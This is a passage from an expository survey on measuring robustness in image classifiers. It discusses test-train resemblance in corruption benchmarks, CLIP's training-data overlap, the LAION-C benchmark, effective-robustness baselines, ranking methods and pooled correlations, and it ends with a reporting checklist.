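The same thing happened with Swag, a text test of common-sense inference that also used a filter to keep questions that were hard for existing models. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that such filtering can make tests that are hard only for the models that existed at the time. Comparisons that use a filtered test should name the model behind the filter and report that test's score separately.

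### Training images that resemble the test

Researchers usually keep the exact test corruptions out of their training methods, as ImageNet-C's creators asked, but those methods can still include similar distortions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of motion blur. Overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph makes it look blurred. Networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour changes did no better.

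To measure this resemblance, they represent each distortion $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the features of an ordinary network. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the training distortions and $c$ ranges over examples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training distortion instead of the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

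They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic distortions and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness.

Next they built ImageNet-C-bar, a test whose ten corruptions are as unlike those of ImageNet-C as possible. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on both tests. The table shows error rates in per cent, so lower is better. Patch Gaussian trains models on images with square patches of noise.

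| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new test with ten unfamiliar types of corruption, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on the new test, so it isn't simply harder. But it is only one sample of possible corruptions, and without two of the ten types, AutoAugment would have done no better than ordinary training.

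Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one group of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar group. They also suggest that robustness to synthetic corruptions may carry over to real ones when the two look alike, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether it does.

### What web-scale models have already seen

The web images used to pretrain a model probably include blurred images, compressed images and drawings like those in robustness tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, for near duplicates of test images. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% when they searched ImageNet's training set. For ordinary ImageNet validation images,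 the rate was lower in LAION-400M (0.14%) than in ImageNet's training set (2.67%).

CLIP was also more accurate on familiar images. It labelled 35% of sketches correctly when the training data held nothing very similar, and up to 69% when it held a near copy. But this is a correlation, and common subjects may be easier for other reasons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore changed the training data:

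1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Remove from the LAION data every image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP on what remains.
4. Test it on the benchmark that guided the removal.

After close copies of the test images were removed, CLIP's training data was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet's training data is. CLIP's accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so close copies can't explain most of its advantage.

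The experiment doesn't show that CLIP could recognise sketches without seeing any in training. Removing the images closest to a sketch of a banana may leave thousands of sketches of other things. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) suggests that those other sketches help. CLIP models trained only on natural images labelled 19.5% of sketches correctly. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the training data covered other styles, including sketches, but only of classes that weren't in the test. The highest achievable figure was 44.3%. A model can thus learn a style from some classes and apply it to others, but this is a weaker ability than handling a style it hasn't seen.

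Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore a test of unfamiliar distortions. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer provides one, because its corruptions are common on the web. Their benchmark uses six highly artificial distortions:

- mosaics, in which small pictures of similar colour replace parts of the photograph;
- digital glitches that displace strips of the image and shift its colours;
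- bent vertical lines that keep the colours but break up the outlines;
- overlapping geometric shapes;
- stickers cut from other images;
- a checkerboard of bright and dark squares.

Each has five levels. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, so that people can take the same test.

The LAION-C paper gives evidence that its distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's to models trained on LAION. The Fréchet inception distance, calculated here with features from a CLIP model, measures how much the overall distributions of two image collections differ. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C also separated models better. Across nine models pretrained on two billion LAION images, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common benchmarks.

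A low score could mean that a distortion has destroyed the picture. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contain much of the information. In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines.

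LAION-C is a better test of unfamiliar distortions than ImageNet-C, but a distortion's difficulty is weak evidence that it is unfamiliar to a model. Its severity levels were also adjusted partly according to where a ViT-B's accuracy fell to chance, so the test depends on one model's failures, though much less directly than ImageNet-A does. Good results on mosaics and stickers may be a poor guide to performance on photos taken through a dirty lens. The benchmark will stay useful only while developers keep its distortions out of their training data.

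### Which accuracy counts as the baseline?

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on a standard test set predicts. It is meant to make models with different standard accuracies comparable. Researchers nearly always use ImageNet as the standard test set, which is reasonable when all the models were trained on ImageNet, but not when some were trained on other data.

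Suppose one model is trained on ImageNet and another on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The ImageNet model scores 70% on an ImageNet test and 50% on a YFCC test, while the YFCC model scores 50% and 70%. Both score 55% on a third test set. The YFCC model does surprisingly well on the third set if ImageNet accuracy is the baseline, but the ImageNet model does if the baseline is YFCC accuracy.

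Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal with real models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the standard test, but the order switched when YFCC was the standard test. Some of CLIP's reported effective robustness may therefore come from using a standard test that suits the ImageNet models better.

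Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b.$$

Using two standard tests instead of one replaces the baseline line with a plane. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 with one standard test, but only 0.6 with two. Adding the second test improved the fit, raising $R^2$ from 0.981 to 0.996. The apparent advantage of CLIP-like models also shrank.

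The smaller gaps don't prove that the models are equally robust. Adding a second predictor can't worsen the fit to the same models, and Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to both groups together. If training on YFCC did improve robustness, the plane could attribute part of the gain to high YFCC accuracy. The method also needs a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders can't build when a company keeps the data private. For YFCC, the researchers had to label images automatically by matching captions to class names. A claim of effective robustness should at least hold with more than one reasonable baseline.

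### Averages and rankings

Researchers usually reduce each model's many scores to one. They can average the accuracies, or use a Borda score, which gives a model one point for every competitor it beats on each test. The two methods can rank models completely differently, as these three invented models show.

| Model | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks | Mean | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70.0% | 3 |
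| B | 81% | 71% | 10% | 54.0% | 4 |
| C | 79% | 69% | 61% | 69.7% | 2 |

Model B has the highest Borda score because it leads on two tests by a single point, and its collapse under attack lowers its Borda score no more than a narrow loss would. The Borda score also depends on which other models are compared. Suppose we add two weaker models, one scoring 78%, 68% and 50% on the three tests and the other 77%, 67% and 40%. Both do better than B under attack, so A now wins with 9 points to B's 8, although the test results for A and B haven't changed.

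*A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranks models by both Borda score and total accuracy, and the two rankings sometimes conflict sharply. After five epochs of fine-tuning, a CLIP ViT-B ranked 14th of 80 by Borda score but 72nd by total accuracy, while a ConvNeXt-B ranked 28th by Borda score and 4th by total accuracy. The CLIP model's mean accuracy was 2.5%, when guessing would give about 1.8% on these datasets, and the ConvNeXt-B's was 21.4%. Many of the networks had barely learned their task, so the rankings depended on tiny differences, measured on at most 1,000 images per test.

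An average also depends on the weight given to each test, which the score itself doesn't show. *OODRobustBench*, by Li and colleagues, gave familiar attacks on shifted images and unfamiliar attacks on ordinary images equal weight in one overall score. The network trained with HE ranked 70th on ordinary images but 3rd overall because it was highly accurate against unfamiliar attacks. Its accuracy on shifted images was unremarkable, so the overall ranking would be a poor guide for someone worried about fog. GRACE's published averages caused a similar problem by mixing attacked and unattacked images.

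### How pooling can create a correlation

Much of the evidence about how different kinds of robustness relate comes from correlations across models, and these correlations depend on which models a study includes. The next table shows two invented families of three models each.

| Family | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 20%, 22%, 24% | 54%, 52%, 50% |
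| Large networks | 50%, 52%, 54% | 74%, 72%, 70% |

Within each family, every gain in robustness to attacks comes with an equal loss in robustness to corruptions, so the correlation between the two is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.96 because the large networks are better at both. A reader who saw only the pooled correlation would expect training against attacks to help with corruptions, but in both families it is associated with a loss. Pooling can also create a correlation when neither family has one.

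In published results, the correlation between robustness tests also depends on which models are pooled. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the mean absolute correlation between tests was 0.850 among large networks but only 0.611 among small ones. Li and colleagues found that the relation between clean accuracy on ordinary and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was much closer to a straight line among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones. These results describe particular collections of models, not the true strength of the relation. Plotting model families in different colours and reporting the correlation within each would expose most cases where the trend within families reverses the pooled trend. Comparing the same network with and without a training method is an even better way to learn what the method does.

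### The minimum to report

A comparison of robustness in image models should state at least:

- the attacks, their number of steps, and whether an image has to survive all of them, plus an attack designed for any new defence;
- the norm, several budgets, the scale of the pixel values, and the image size at which the attacker works;
- clean accuracy, robust accuracy, accuracy for each type of corruption and accuracy for each natural shift, before any average;
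- the number of test images, which determines the margin of error;
- the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data and the augmentations, with any known resemblance to the test images;
- the training recipe along with the architecture;
- the standard test set and the baseline models behind any figure for effective robustness;
- the models behind any correlation, with separate results for each family.
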